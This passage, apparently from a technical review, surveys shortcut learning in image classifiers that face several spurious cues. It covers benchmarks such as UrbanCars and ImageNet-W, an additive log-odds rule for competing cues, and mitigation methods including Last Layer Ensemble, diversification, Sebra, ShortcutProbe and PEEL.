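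The environments are unusual for IRM because the share of urban cars differs greatly between them. In the training set, the environment with an urban background and an urban object has 3,610 urban cars and 10 country cars, while each mixed environment has 190 of each. If a network recognizes the type of car correctly 90% of the time, a car that looks urban to it is actually urban with a probability of 99.97% in the first environment, 90% in the mixed ones and about 2% in the environment where both cues are country. The core feature therefore violates IRM's constraint unless recognition is perfect, so the penalty may discourage the feature the designer wants the network to use.

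Some of IRM's gain might also come from how it weights the environments. Its objective adds up their risks with equal weight. Weighting the four combinations equally lowers the share of images whose background matches the car from 95% to about 75%, which makes the shortcut less useful even without the penalty. A run with the same weights and no penalty would separate the two effects.

An earlier experiment had worse results. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) introduced Biased MNIST, in which each image has a digit in one cell of a three-by-three grid. Seven cues predict the digit: its colour and position, the background colour, the type and colour of a texture, and the shape and colour of distracting objects in the other cells. Each cue has ten values and matches the digit in 70% of training images but only 10% of test images.

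In the main comparison, each run used labels for one of the seven cues, and the scores are averaged over all seven choices. ERM reached 42.0%, IRMv1 38.7% and group DRO 27.2%. Learning from failure, which uses no cue labels, did best with 56.6%, although it collapsed on Multi-Color MNIST. All the methods were tuned on unbiased validation data.

Models trained with Group DRO relied little on the labelled cue but heavily on the unlabelled ones, as on UrbanCars. Models trained with IRMv1 relied on labelled and unlabelled cues to a similar degree, so IRMv1 did not remove reliance even on the cue it had labels for.

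Both methods lost accuracy as Shrestha and colleagues went from one labelled cue to seven, and both stayed below ERM throughout. Seven cues with ten values each have ten million combinations, far more than there are images in MNIST, so nearly all groups are empty. UrbanCars, where complete labels did help, has only four combinations.

These scores are weak evidence about IRM as originally proposed. Shrestha and colleagues used their groups as IRM's environments. They describe a group as a combination of label and cue values, but the number of groups they give for Biased MNIST counts only combinations of cue values. If the label was part of the definition, every environment contained a single digit. The best classifier for an environment of sevens always answers "seven", so comparing such environments cannot show which features are stable.

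They also ran both methods on GQA-OOD, a set of questions about photographs with unevenly distributed answers. ERM scored 44.8%. With a simple division into common and rare answers, IRMv1 scored 47.2% and group DRO 46.9%. With 133,328 fine-grained groups, IRMv1 fell to 33.8% and group DRO to 19.4%. IRMv1's score fell less, though each figure comes from a single run.

### A watermark in ImageNet

Multi-Color MNIST, UrbanCars and Biased MNIST contain deliberately inserted cues, but Li and colleagues also found an unplanned one in ImageNet. Many of its training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has this watermark. ResNet-50 correctly classified 48% of those validation photographs, compared with 76% of all validation images.

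ImageNet-W is a test of reliance on the watermark, with a transparent line of Chinese text laid over every validation image. The text lowered ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. Covering part of each image could explain the overall fall, but not the rise for cartons. English text in the same place lowered overall accuracy by only about 6 points.

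Across the models tested in 2023, accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average but rose by 26.7 for cartons. Larger models and larger training sets reduced the effect but did not remove it. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, lost 3.6 to 4.9 points overall and gained 12 to 16 on cartons, depending on the version. Watermarked cartons also appear in LAION, a web collection used to train some of those versions.

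Researchers can use ImageNet-W with existing tests for texture and background to check whether reducing a model's reliance on one natural shortcut increases its reliance on another. The table shows results for three augmentations, each aimed at one cue, applied while retraining only ResNet-50's last layer.

| Training | Accuracy change with watermark | Carton accuracy change | Texture gap | Background gap |
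|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | −25.40 | +30 | −69.43 | −5.19 |
| Random watermarks | −5.78 | +14 | −69.31 | −5.34 |
| Altered textures | −25.93 | +36 | −63.99 | −5.66 |
| Altered backgrounds | −25.01 | +36 | −68.41 | −4.67 |

Each augmentation reduced reliance on the cue it targeted but made at least one other measure worse. Li and colleagues count all three as examples of the Whac-a-Mole effect, but the side effects are much smaller than those on UrbanCars. The background gap grew by less than half a point, and since ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, the rise from +30 to +36 on cartons amounts to three photographs. Retraining only the last layer may also have limited how far reliance could shift.

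Comparisons between pretrained models gave larger differences. SWAG, an image model trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, did far better than an ordinary model of the same size on ImageNet-R, which tests drawings and other renditions of objects, with a gap of −19.79 against −50.36. With only the last layer retrained, however, SWAG had the larger background gap, at −10.39 against −5.36. The two models differ in much more than their treatment of texture, so SWAG's worse result on backgrounds may not be a consequence of relying less on texture.

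### Newer vision models

More recent work mostly concerns models that combine images and text, and the Whac-a-Mole effect appears in at least one version of CLIP. Alavi pasted birds onto land and water scenes, as in Waterbirds, and added a watermark that matched the type of bird in 90% of training images. With ResNet-50, randomizing the background during training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomizing the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. With a CLIP vision transformer, both accuracies also fell on average, whether Alavi retrained the whole network or only its last layer.

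Such experiments depend on exact control over each cue. With ordinary photographs, accuracy is a less reliable guide to which cues a model uses. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tests 18 versions of CLIP. In one example, the model correctly identifies a water ouzel from the surrounding water. In another, it mistakes a jaguar for a cheetah while attending to the animal. Most failures in the tests came from confusing similar categories, so a fall in accuracy on an unusual background may have little to do with the background.

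It is also unclear how shortcuts of different strength combine. *MiMu* (2025), a study of transformers trained on data with several shortcuts, reports that performance with a strong and a weak shortcut together can lie between the results for each alone. It suggests that the weak shortcut makes the models rely somewhat less on the strong one, but leaves study of the interaction to later work.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests large vision-language models with questions about real images in which a familiar association leads to the wrong answer. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples made models more accurate on kinds of spurious cue absent from the fine-tuning data, but somewhat reduced their overall performance. This is more encouraging than the one-label results on UrbanCars, where training against one cue made the network worse at handling the other.

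## Which shortcut a network relies on, and why removing one exposes another

In UrbanCars, ERM's early predictions followed the background far more than the second object, although both cues match the label equally often. A network's preference also depends on how easily it can learn each feature. Bell and colleagues therefore criticize mutual information, a common measure of spurious correlation that captures only how closely the cue and the label go together.

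### Simple features win

The main experiments on ease of learning are from 2020 and 2021 and use networks that are small by current standards. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify examples as accurately as possible using that feature alone. If all positive examples have high values of the feature and all negative examples have low values, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands along the feature, the boundary needs four pieces.

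One experiment used datasets with one simple feature and 49 banded ones, each of which determined the label on its own. The trained networks used only the simple feature. Shuffling its values among the examples reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the banded features at once made no difference. The result was the same with 249 banded features.

It also held for images that showed either a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks classified these perfectly by the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when that was the task.

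In one experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature a worse predictor than the banded ones. It was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so a rule based on it could be right at most 95% of the time, while the banded features predicted every label. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data. Their training accuracy was between 98% and almost 100%, so they had memorized most of the exceptions without learning the banded features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the banded ones and scored 100%.

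Banded features are artificial, and we can't count the straight pieces a decision boundary would need to recognize a natural object such as a cow. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier work relied on semi-synthetic data because it lacked a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They define simplicity bias rigorously and show that it occurs, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

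Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on images of simple figures whose colour, scale, shape and orientation always varied together, so any one of these cues was enough to determine which of three labels was right. They then tested the networks on images where the cues pointed to different labels. A plain feed-forward network and a vision transformer followed colour almost every time and were at chance on the other cues. A ResNet also preferred colour but made some use of scale, less of shape and least of orientation. The ranking hardly varied over ten runs. When colour no longer predicted the label, scale became the preferred cue.

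On photographs of faces, the networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age. None of the three cues fully accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on faces where all three agreed. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue, though a mixture of the three might also explain the accuracy.

They explain the ranking by arguing that colour has a shorter description than shape, and that many more settings of a network's weights implement simple functions than complex ones. The preferences did correlate with estimates of each cue's complexity. This supports the explanation, but with seven cues in two datasets, it does little to rule out others.

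### Language or code

Language models also rely on some cues more than others. In 2026, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to distinguish Spanish passages containing code from English prose. They then gave it Spanish prose and English passages containing code, and it sorted them by language. They repeated the experiment with 663 pairs of features, drawn from 37 that included hedging, medical topics, lying and sycophancy.

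From the results, the researchers gave each feature a strength score. As with chess ratings, the difference between two scores predicts which feature the model will rely on and how strongly. When they left out one pair of features and predicted its result from the other pairs, the prediction was correct 92.4% of the time. Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest features, so a classifier meant to detect sycophancy could easily learn something else that happened to accompany it in the training data.

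The scores depend on the training method as well as the text. The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and the probes' scores correlated only weakly with those from fine-tuning. Naming the wanted feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it but barely affected the probes.

For some pairs of features, giving each feature a single score could not correctly predict which one the model would use. The model classified by mood when trained to distinguish confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, but by confidence when the confident passages were sad and the hedged ones happy. AI tools did most of the work, and the researchers estimate about an 80% chance that their overall account is correct.

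### An additive rule for several cues

A contest between two features does not show what happens when three or more compete. Alavi derives a rule for that case from a simple linear model. Each image has a core feature and several cues, and each of these agrees with the label with its own probability $p$, independently of the others once the label is fixed. Given unlimited data, logistic regression then weights each feature by its log-odds,

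$$s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A mitigation method covers a cue by randomizing it in every training image. The cue is then right half the time, its log-odds are zero, and it drops out of the decision. For images whose core feature points to the right label, the margin is

$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{matching}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j$$

where both sums run over the uncovered cues. The classifier is right when $M$ is positive.

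Suppose the core feature predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, cue A 95% and cue B 85%. Their log-odds are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.73. The table gives the margin for each kind of image.

| Cues in the image | Nothing covered | B covered | A covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match the label | 6.88 | 5.14 | 3.93 | 2.20 |
| Only A misleads | 0.99 | −0.75 | 3.93 | 2.20 |
| Only B misleads | 3.41 | 5.14 | 0.46 | 2.20 |
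| Both mislead | −2.48 | −0.75 | 0.46 | 2.20 |

With nothing covered, the classifier takes a majority vote of the core feature, A and B. If only A misleads, the core feature and B outvote it. Covering B leaves only A and the core feature, and A outweighs the core feature, so the classifier now gets those images wrong. The worst margin still improves, from −2.48 to −0.75. If A is covered instead, the classifier gets every group right, because the core feature outweighs B.

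This is the Whac-a-Mole effect, but the weight of A stays at 2.94, so the classifier has not replaced B with A. In general, covering a cue that matches the label lowers the margin by that cue's log-odds, and a right answer becomes wrong if the margin was no larger than those log-odds. Covering a cue can never lower the worst group's margin, because every cue still visible in that group points to the wrong label.

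Validation on data like the training set would favour covering B, which is the wrong repair. The majority vote is right on 97.4% of such data. Covering B lowers accuracy to 95%, because the classifier then always follows A, while covering A lowers it to 90%, the accuracy of the core feature. Worst-group accuracy would not show the damage from covering B either, because the classifier gets every image wrong when both cues mislead, whether or not B is covered.

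Under the rule, every group is safe once the core feature's log-odds exceed the sum of the uncovered cues' log-odds. Some cues can therefore stay uncovered, but weak ones add up. A cue that is right 60% of the time has log-odds of only 0.41, so it takes six of them to outweigh a core feature that is right 90% of the time.

Alavi also proves a version of the result for training data in which the core feature and the uncovered cues always predict the label correctly. Their log-odds are then infinite, so the result uses the square of each feature's numerical size instead. A large, conspicuous cue therefore counts for more than a faint one, even though both predict perfectly.

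In simulations that met the model's assumptions, with 100,000 training examples, the rule was wrong for 0.39% of the groups, all of them close to a tie. It predicted that covering a cue would break a group in 813 cases, and it was right in 98.4% of them. When Alavi edited only half of the training examples, 35% of these predictions were right, because the covered cues kept part of their weight.

### Cats and dogs with four cues

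Alavi tested a deep network on the photographs of cats and dogs with a corner patch, a tint, a border and a grating. For each of the 16 possible sets of covered cues, Alavi trained a ResNet-18 from scratch five times and measured its accuracy on all 16 combinations of matching and misleading cues.

Worst-group accuracy was 0% with no cues covered and 70.9% with all of them covered. It stayed near zero when only some were covered, with one exception, which fits the rule. The animals alone support about 73% accuracy, or log-odds of about 1, while each cue has log-odds of 2.94, so a single uncovered cue outweighs the animal. The exception was the set that left only the tint uncovered, which reached 22%.

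The next table shows how accuracy changed when Alavi covered one more cue.

| The newly covered cue | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Had misled | Rise | +28.1 points |
| Had matched, while another uncovered cue misled | Fall | −32.7 points |
| Had matched, and no uncovered cue misled | None | −8.5 points |

Of the individual changes that were statistically significant, 97.6% had the predicted sign. The prediction in the last row failed. Most of the loss came from covering the final cue, which lowered the score by 24.5 points on average. Many of these cats and dogs are hard to recognize, and matching cues had been leading the network to the right label when the animal's own features pointed to the wrong one. The margins above don't cover such cases because they assume that the core feature points to the right label.

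The best evidence for additivity comes from a different calculation, in which Alavi measured how much each cue alone shifted the network's output on each image, then added these shifts to predict accuracy when several cues misled at once. The predictions explained 99.6% of the variance. Because the calculation used measured effects, it shows that the cues' effects add up in this network, but not that each effect equals the cue's log-odds.

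When there were eight cues instead of four, training a network to ignore half of them did not teach it to ignore the rest. Covering four cues lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 47.3% on images where one or more of the other four were misleading and none of the covered ones were. Accuracy fell significantly in 11 of the 15 groups of such images and rose in none. The remaining four groups each had a single misleading cue, which the three other uncovered cues could still outweigh.

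### Waterbirds with a watermark

On the version of Waterbirds with an added watermark, covering either cue lowered accuracy on images where only the other cue was misleading. The next table shows these losses and the gains for a pretrained ResNet-50.

| Covered | Only the background misleads | Only the watermark misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | 99.5% | 93.5% | 93.4% |
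| Watermark | 86.2% | 99.5% | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.2% |

Covering the background is clearly worthwhile here, since the worst group gains 27 points and the group it harms loses four. It would still be the wrong choice for someone whose future images all had forged watermarks on ordinary backgrounds.

Alavi compared four steps that each cover one more cue, across four groups of images. In 12 of the 16 cases, accuracy changed by at least a point in the same direction in every run, always the direction the rule predicts. This is fairly weak evidence for the rule, because almost any theory would predict that removing a cue helps where it misled and hurts where it helped. The average margins also don't explain the size of the changes. Alavi points out that, on average, the network responds more strongly to the bird than to the background and watermark combined, so no group as a whole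 should change from right to wrong. The losses come from individual birds that are hard to recognize.

After Alavi covered the watermark, the network's response to the background rose from 4.4 to 5.0, but its response to the bird rose from 9.3 to 11.2, so it did not come to rely more on the background relative to the bird. The evidence is clearer for a version of CLIP with only its last layer retrained. When Alavi covered the background, this network's response to the watermark fell from 5.6 to 4.9, yet its accuracy on images with a misleading watermark fell from 96.2% to 89.5%. Small differences in these responses mean little because their scale varies between training runs, but a network can evidently lose accuracy without becoming more sensitive to the cue that misleads it.

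### When an edit changes the animal

Software that randomizes a background may also damage the bird or replace it with another species while the label stays the same. In the linear model, such errors make the core feature less reliable, and a group fails abruptly once the share of faulty edits passes a threshold. In the worked example, that threshold is about 6% when only A is covered and 50% when both cues are covered.

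The networks did not follow these predictions closely. With all four cues covered on the cats and dogs, worst-group accuracy fell gradually, from 73.3% with no bad edits to 54.7% when 30% of the edits swapped the animal. Before the Waterbirds experiment, Alavi predicted that the network would tolerate 10% bad edits with only the background covered and 50% with both cues covered. With only the background covered, 5% bad edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. With both cues covered, the network labelled every image a landbird once 20% of the edits were bad.

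The original calculation assumed equal classes, but only 21% of the birds are waterbirds. Correcting for this gives thresholds of 3% and 21%, which match the results. But Alavi derived the correction after seeing the original calculation fail, so it needs a test on new data.

### What the rule leaves out

The additive rule starts from features that are already separate numbers, so it does not predict which features a deep network will learn from pixels. Each of the four cues in the cat and dog images is right 95% of the time, so their log-odds are equal, but the ERM network responded about twice as strongly to the patch and the border as to the tint and the grating. With a stronger tint and grating, the ranking of the cues changed from run to run, so Alavi weakened both to make it stable. The experiments of Shah and colleagues are a stronger counterexample, since their networks ignored perfectly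 predictive features and relied on one that was right 95% of the time.

The network may not have learned the core feature at all. After ordinary training on the cats and dogs, retraining only the last layer with all four cues randomized gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, compared with about 71% for retraining the whole network. The earlier layers had apparently learned too little about the animals for a new last layer to use. On Waterbirds, where the network was pretrained, retraining only the last layer was just 2.5 points worse than retraining the whole network.

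The rule also assumes that the cues are independent given the label. Suppose B is an exact copy of A in the training data, and both are right 95% of the time. Together they carry no more information than one of them, so a classifier might give each half of the 2.94. If A is wrong at test time but B is right, they cancel and the core feature determines the prediction. If B had been randomized in training, A would have the full weight and would override the core feature. Removing B therefore increases reliance on A, which cannot happen in Alavi's logistic model. Real cues often overlap in this way. Forests, shade and a certain camera setting may all occur together.

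Something similar happened on the cats and dogs even though their cues were independent. In one of the five runs, the ERM network hardly used the grating. Randomizing it changed the output by 0.08 on average, less than harmless edits such as added noise did. After Alavi covered the other three cues and retrained the network, randomizing the grating changed the output by 2.97. Under the additive rule, the grating's weight should not have changed. The result looks more like what Scimeca and colleagues observed, where networks relied on scale once colour was no longer available. A search for the original network's shortcuts could have missed the grating, because that network hardly used it.

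## Methods for several shortcuts and the information they need

Lin and colleagues proved that the training data alone cannot identify the spurious cues, so every method for handling several shortcuts needs other information. This may be a list of cue types, unlabelled data from another source, held-out images that the network misclassifies, or software that changes only one part of an image.

### A list of cue types

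Li and colleagues, who built UrbanCars, propose Last Layer Ensemble for designers who know the number and types of the cues but have no cue labels for individual training images. For each type, the designer supplies an augmentation that alters the cue. On UrbanCars, one augmentation swaps backgrounds between urban and country cars, and another swaps the second objects.

Training a single classifier on all the altered images may not work because augmentations can conflict. For example, altering the textures in ImageNet can make the watermark more conspicuous. Li and colleagues therefore train a separate last layer for each augmentation, and one for unaltered images, on a shared feature extractor. Another layer, the selector, is trained to predict which augmentation an image has undergone. At test time, it estimates which kind of alteration a new image resembles and weights the outputs of the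 last layers accordingly. Because these predictions depend on the cues, Li and colleagues block the selector's training signal from reaching the feature extractor, so that it doesn't train the extractor to encode them.

On UrbanCars, in-distribution accuracy was 96.7%, and the background, object and combined gaps were −2.1, −2.7 and −5.9 percentage points. Accuracy was therefore 90.8% when both cues were misleading, compared with 28.4% for ERM. The next table shows the results on ImageNet, where Li and colleagues retrained only the last layers of a ResNet-50.

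| Training | Accuracy change with watermark | Carton accuracy change | Texture gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | −25.40 | +30 | −69.43 | −5.19 |
| All augmentations, one last layer | −6.71 | +18 | −66.81 | −5.08 |
| Separate last layers, plain average | −17.77 | +36 | −66.45 | −4.81 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −6.18 | +10 | −61.00 | −3.82 |

The selector matters most for the watermark, where averaging the last layers instead loses much of the benefit. One shared last layer does nearly as well as the full method on overall accuracy with a watermark, and slightly better on the drawings and other renditions in ImageNet-R. The evidence for separate layers therefore comes mainly from the other three columns.

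Last Layer Ensemble covers only the cues its designer lists. No augmentation targets an unlisted cue, and by the additive rule, accuracy may even fall on images where that cue misleads. The UrbanCars result also used more information than the method formally requires, because Li and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on validation images labelled for both cues to decide when to stop training.

### Some knowledge of the core feature

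A designer may know some of the features a classifier should use, such as the shape of a bird's beak, but not the cues it should ignore. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studies linear classifiers that combine known core features with features from a pretrained network. The pretrained features mix other core features with spurious cues. Regularization penalizes large weights on the pretrained features but not on the known ones, in the hope of removing the cues' influence.

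The penalty does not distinguish a cue from an unknown core feature. If the two are perfectly correlated in training, a model trained with an L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights, may put all the weight on the cue. Hong and colleagues show that an L2 penalty, which sums the squared weights, also suppresses core features.

They state that an L2 penalty never increases a cue's weight, but this seems too strong. Suppose the label equals an unknown core feature, and a cue has a correlation of 0.9 with that feature, both with variance 1. Without a penalty, the best weights are 1 for the core feature and 0 for the cue. An L2 penalty of strength 0.1 changes them to 0.725 and 0.225, so the total weight falls but the cue's weight rises.

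### Unlabelled data in which the cues come apart

If shape, colour and a corner patch all predict the label perfectly in training, several rules fit the data equally well. Diversification methods train several predictors that fit the training data but give different answers on unlabelled data, in the hope that one of them learns the core feature. The two main methods are DivDis, from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), and D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* (2022).

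Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, write both methods as one objective for $K$ predictors $h_1, \dots, h_K$:

$$\min_{h_1,\dots,h_K} \sum_{i} L_{\text{train}}(h_i) + \frac{\alpha}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} A(h_i, h_j)$$

Here $L_{\text{train}}$ is the loss on the labelled training data, $A$ measures how similar two predictors' predictions are on the unlabelled data, and $\alpha$ is the weight on $A$. D-BAT starts with an ordinary ERM network and adds predictors one at a time. Its $A$ rewards disagreement on every unlabelled image. DivDis trains all its predictors together on a shared feature extractor, and its $A$ rewards statistically independent predictions, which agree on half of the images when there are two equally common labels.

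This difference determines which unlabelled data each method needs. Suppose the first predictor follows a spurious cue. If the cue is misleading on every unlabelled image, a predictor that uses the core feature disagrees with the first one everywhere, which is what D-BAT trains for. If the cue is misleading on half of the images, the core predictor is independent of the first, which is what DivDis trains for. Benoit and colleagues proved this for a simple two-dimensional task, using a version of DivDis that trains its predictors in sequence. They confirmed the pattern on images that pair a handwritten 0 or 1 with a car or truck. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the unlabelled data had the wrong mix, and tuning $\alpha$ or adding predictors did not recover the loss. If the cue matches the label on every unlabelled image, neither method can do better than chance.

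In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues used two spurious rules. They split the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into two groups of five, and trained D-BAT only on images where the correct label matched both rules. A plain feed-forward network learns one rule most readily, and a ResNet-18 learns the other. In the unlabelled data, one rule was always wrong and the other was right half the time.

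| Rule that is always wrong in the unlabelled data | Feed-forward network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The one the feed-forward network prefers | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The one the ResNet prefers | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The unlabelled data broke both correlations each time, but D-BAT was close to chance unless the data fully reversed the rule the network had learned first. Someone choosing the unlabelled data would therefore have to know which cues exist and which shortcut the network learns first.

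Adding predictors, which ought to help when there are more cues, did not improve the results. On a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matches the bird in training, D-BAT's best predictor had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% with two, three, four or five predictors. For DivDis, the figure stayed between 48.4% and 51.7%. With two labels, three predictors cannot all disagree with one another about an image, so a third can add little diversity under D-BAT's objective. Benoit and colleagues also prove that a set of predictors can satisfy the diversity requirement without any of them beating chance, even if there are nearly twice as many predictors as test images.

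*Agree to Disagree* also acknowledges a risk when the unlabelled images are easy to distinguish from the training images, for example because they come from another camera. The second predictor can then keep using the original cue and simply predict differently from the first on the unlabelled images, in which case the method adds a shortcut.

Someone also has to choose the final predictor. DivDis uses a few labelled examples from the target data, and Benoit and colleagues mention human supervision as an alternative. Their experiments assume an oracle that always picks the best predictor, so their accuracies are upper limits. If the core feature always determines the label, one labelled image on which two predictors disagree is enough to rule out one of them. But that image has to come from data where the spurious cues no longer match the label.

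### Inferring the cues from how a network learns

Two methods from 2025 try to find the cues without a list of them or unlabelled data. *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the more spurious cues an image contains, the sooner a network learns to classify it. EIIL makes a similar assumption but sorts the images only once, into two environments, whereas Sebra ranks them.

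Sebra trains a network and removes each image once the predicted probability of its correct class passes a threshold. The order of removal is the ranking. Suppose cows usually appear on grass in daylight, and camels on sand at night. The network first learns the backgrounds, and Sebra removes the images that the network can classify by background. The network then has to learn the lighting, and only after that the animals. Sebra gives more weight to the images that the network has nearly learned, so that the network finishes learning one cue before starting on the next.

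A second network then trains on pairs of images from the same class. Two cow images with the same rank probably share the same cues, so training pushes their internal representations apart. A cow image with a later rank probably has fewer of those cues than an earlier one, so training pulls the two representations together.

On UrbanCars, the ranking correlated at 0.85 with the order implied by the true cue labels, compared with 0.12 for a ranking from ordinary training. The final network reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, close to the 75.7% that Kappiyath and colleagues report for group DRO with labels for both cues. They tuned the method on a small validation set with cue labels.

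Alavi reran the original Sebra code on the rebuilt UrbanCars in 2026. Worst-group accuracy was 67.7% with early stopping on labelled validation images, and 60.3% at the last epoch, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points over three runs. The last-epoch networks had an object gap of −14.8, compared with −10.1 for ERM, so the Whac-a-Mole effect may have returned, although this gap also varied widely. Sebra's underlying assumption also fails if a faint cue is harder to learn than the animal, because Sebra will then treat the clearest pictures of animals as the most spurious.

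Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, look for cues in a trained network's mistakes. If the network labels both a duck and a sparrow "waterbird", the two pictures may share a feature, such as water, that causes this answer. The method has two stages:

1. **Find the shared features.** Take held-out images that the network assigns to the same class, some correctly and some wrongly. Search for a small set of directions in the network's internal representation that is enough to produce the same answer for all of them.
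2. **Retrain the last layer.** Keep the loss on the complete representations low while making the loss on the shared directions high, so that those directions alone no longer reveal the class.

The method needs class labels for the held-out images but no cue labels. In the original tests, its worst-group accuracy was 90.8% on Waterbirds, 83.4% on CelebA and 75.0% on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. ERM scored 80.3%, 45.6% and 22.0%.

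Much of the gain on Waterbirds probably comes from the held-out data. Deep feature reweighting reached 90.3% there when Zheng and colleagues ran it with only class labels. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced, so even an ordinary last layer trained on it gains little from using the background. CelebA's validation set isn't balanced in this way, and ShortcutProbe did 11 points better than deep feature reweighting on that dataset. The search for shared directions therefore seems to help on CelebA, although even randomly chosen directions gave some improvement on CheXpert.

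ShortcutProbe can't find shortcuts unless the network makes mistakes that reveal them. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the held-out images with training images on Waterbirds, the method barely improved on ERM, because the network had already classified most of the training images correctly. Alavi found the same problem on Spawrious, where the held-out images came from the training environments and ERM misclassified fewer than ten per class. ShortcutProbe scored 55.1% on the one-to-one version and 32.7% on the many-to-many version, compared with 55.1% and 34.1% for ERM.

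### Editing the suspected cue

An edit that replaces a background and keeps the car tests directly whether a network relies on the background. Alavi's method, PEEL (propose, edit, evaluate, learn), uses such edits to find shortcuts and then to remove them:

1. Train a network with ERM and list candidate edits, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Apply each edit to held-out images. An automatic validator rejects results in which the core feature seems to have changed.
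3. Measure how much each edit changes the network's output on average. Keep the edits that change it significantly more than harmless alterations do, such as mirroring or cropping.
4. Audit 50 accepted images for each remaining edit. Discard the edit if the share that changed the core feature could plausibly exceed 15%.
5. Retrain on edited copies of all the training images, with a penalty if the network answers differently for the original and the copy.
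6. Repeat from step 2 until no new edit qualifies.

Step 3 measures the size of the output rather than whether the predicted class changes, because redundant cues can mask one another. With eight cues on pictures of cats and dogs, changing one rarely altered the prediction because the other seven outweighed it. A test based on changed predictions found no cues in three of five runs, while the test based on output size found all eight.

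On UrbanCars, swapping the background changed the output by about 5.0, and swapping the second object changed it by about 4.5. Harmless alterations changed it by at most 1.8. PEEL kept both edits. PEEL also tested replacing the car with one of the other type while keeping the label, and this edit failed the audit, as it should. After retraining, no further edit qualified.

PEEL needs a list of candidate edits. A variant called MD-PEEL proposes its own by comparing the images that are hardest for the network with those it classifies most confidently. One model describes the images, and another turns the differences between the two groups into hypotheses, such as "a countryside setting". On UrbanCars, MD-PEEL identified both the background and the object. But the hard images came from a validation set in which the cues were balanced, so many of them had misleading cues. On the many-to-many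 version of Spawrious, where the held-out images resembled the training images, few hypotheses were about the location.

### Edits that go wrong

When a faulty edit turns a cow on grass into a camel on grass but keeps the label "cow", it adds a mislabelled image to a rare group that the network needs to learn. A network that fits this image will misclassify real camels on grass.

Alavi proves that a single such image can make a linear classifier ignore the core feature if the classifier is trained without regularization, all the other labels are correct, and the uncovered cues always match those labels. In a simulation with 1,000 images, one faulty edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero as soon as the classifier had fitted it. Regularization made the classifier more tolerant of such errors.

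Deep networks were less fragile, but they still needed the audit. Without it, PEEL accepted an edit that swapped the animal, and worst-group accuracy fell from 71.3% to 60.8% on the cats and dogs and from 98.2% to 85.6% on the version of Waterbirds with a watermark. The penalty in step 5 can also make faulty edits more harmful. When 10% of the edits on Waterbirds were faulty, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it, probably because the penalty trains the network to give the same answer for two different birds.

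An audit of 50 edits may be too small to rule out a 5% share of faulty edits, which caused a 30-point drop on Waterbirds when only the background was covered. If none of the 50 is faulty, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 5.8% of all edits are. To show that the share is below 3%, the auditor would have to inspect at least 99 edits and find none faulty.

Edits can also fail by leaving the cue unchanged. MD-PEEL can generate its edits with an image model that protects the main object and repaints the rest. The repainting rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted test edits changed the type of background. The validator often accepted edits in which a separate detector still found the old background. On CelebA, the image model had trouble changing a person's apparent gender without altering the hair, and worst-group accuracy was no better than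 ERM's.

Generating the edits with a network did not work either. Alavi tested an adversary trained to find edits that change the classifier's output, and used CLIP to validate them. The adversary painted over the main object, and CLIP still accepted 79% to 92% of these edits.

When valid edits are easy to make, finding out which cues matter may be unnecessary. In an experiment on judging whether one sentence follows from another, Alavi had 12 ways of rewriting the sentences. Training on all 12 gave 64.7% accuracy on a test of misleading cues, compared with 62.4% for those PEEL selected, 62.8% for those MD-PEEL selected and 59.0% for ERM.

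### The 2026 comparison on UrbanCars

Alavi also compared most of these methods on UrbanCars under one training schedule. The table gives the average worst-group accuracy over three runs.

| Method | Information about the cues | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 20.0% |
| Sebra, last epoch | None | 60.3% |
| MD-PEEL, generated edits | Balanced validation images, image-editing model | 72.0% |
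| Group DRO | Labels for both cues in training and validation | 80.5% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Labels for both cues in validation | 86.9% |
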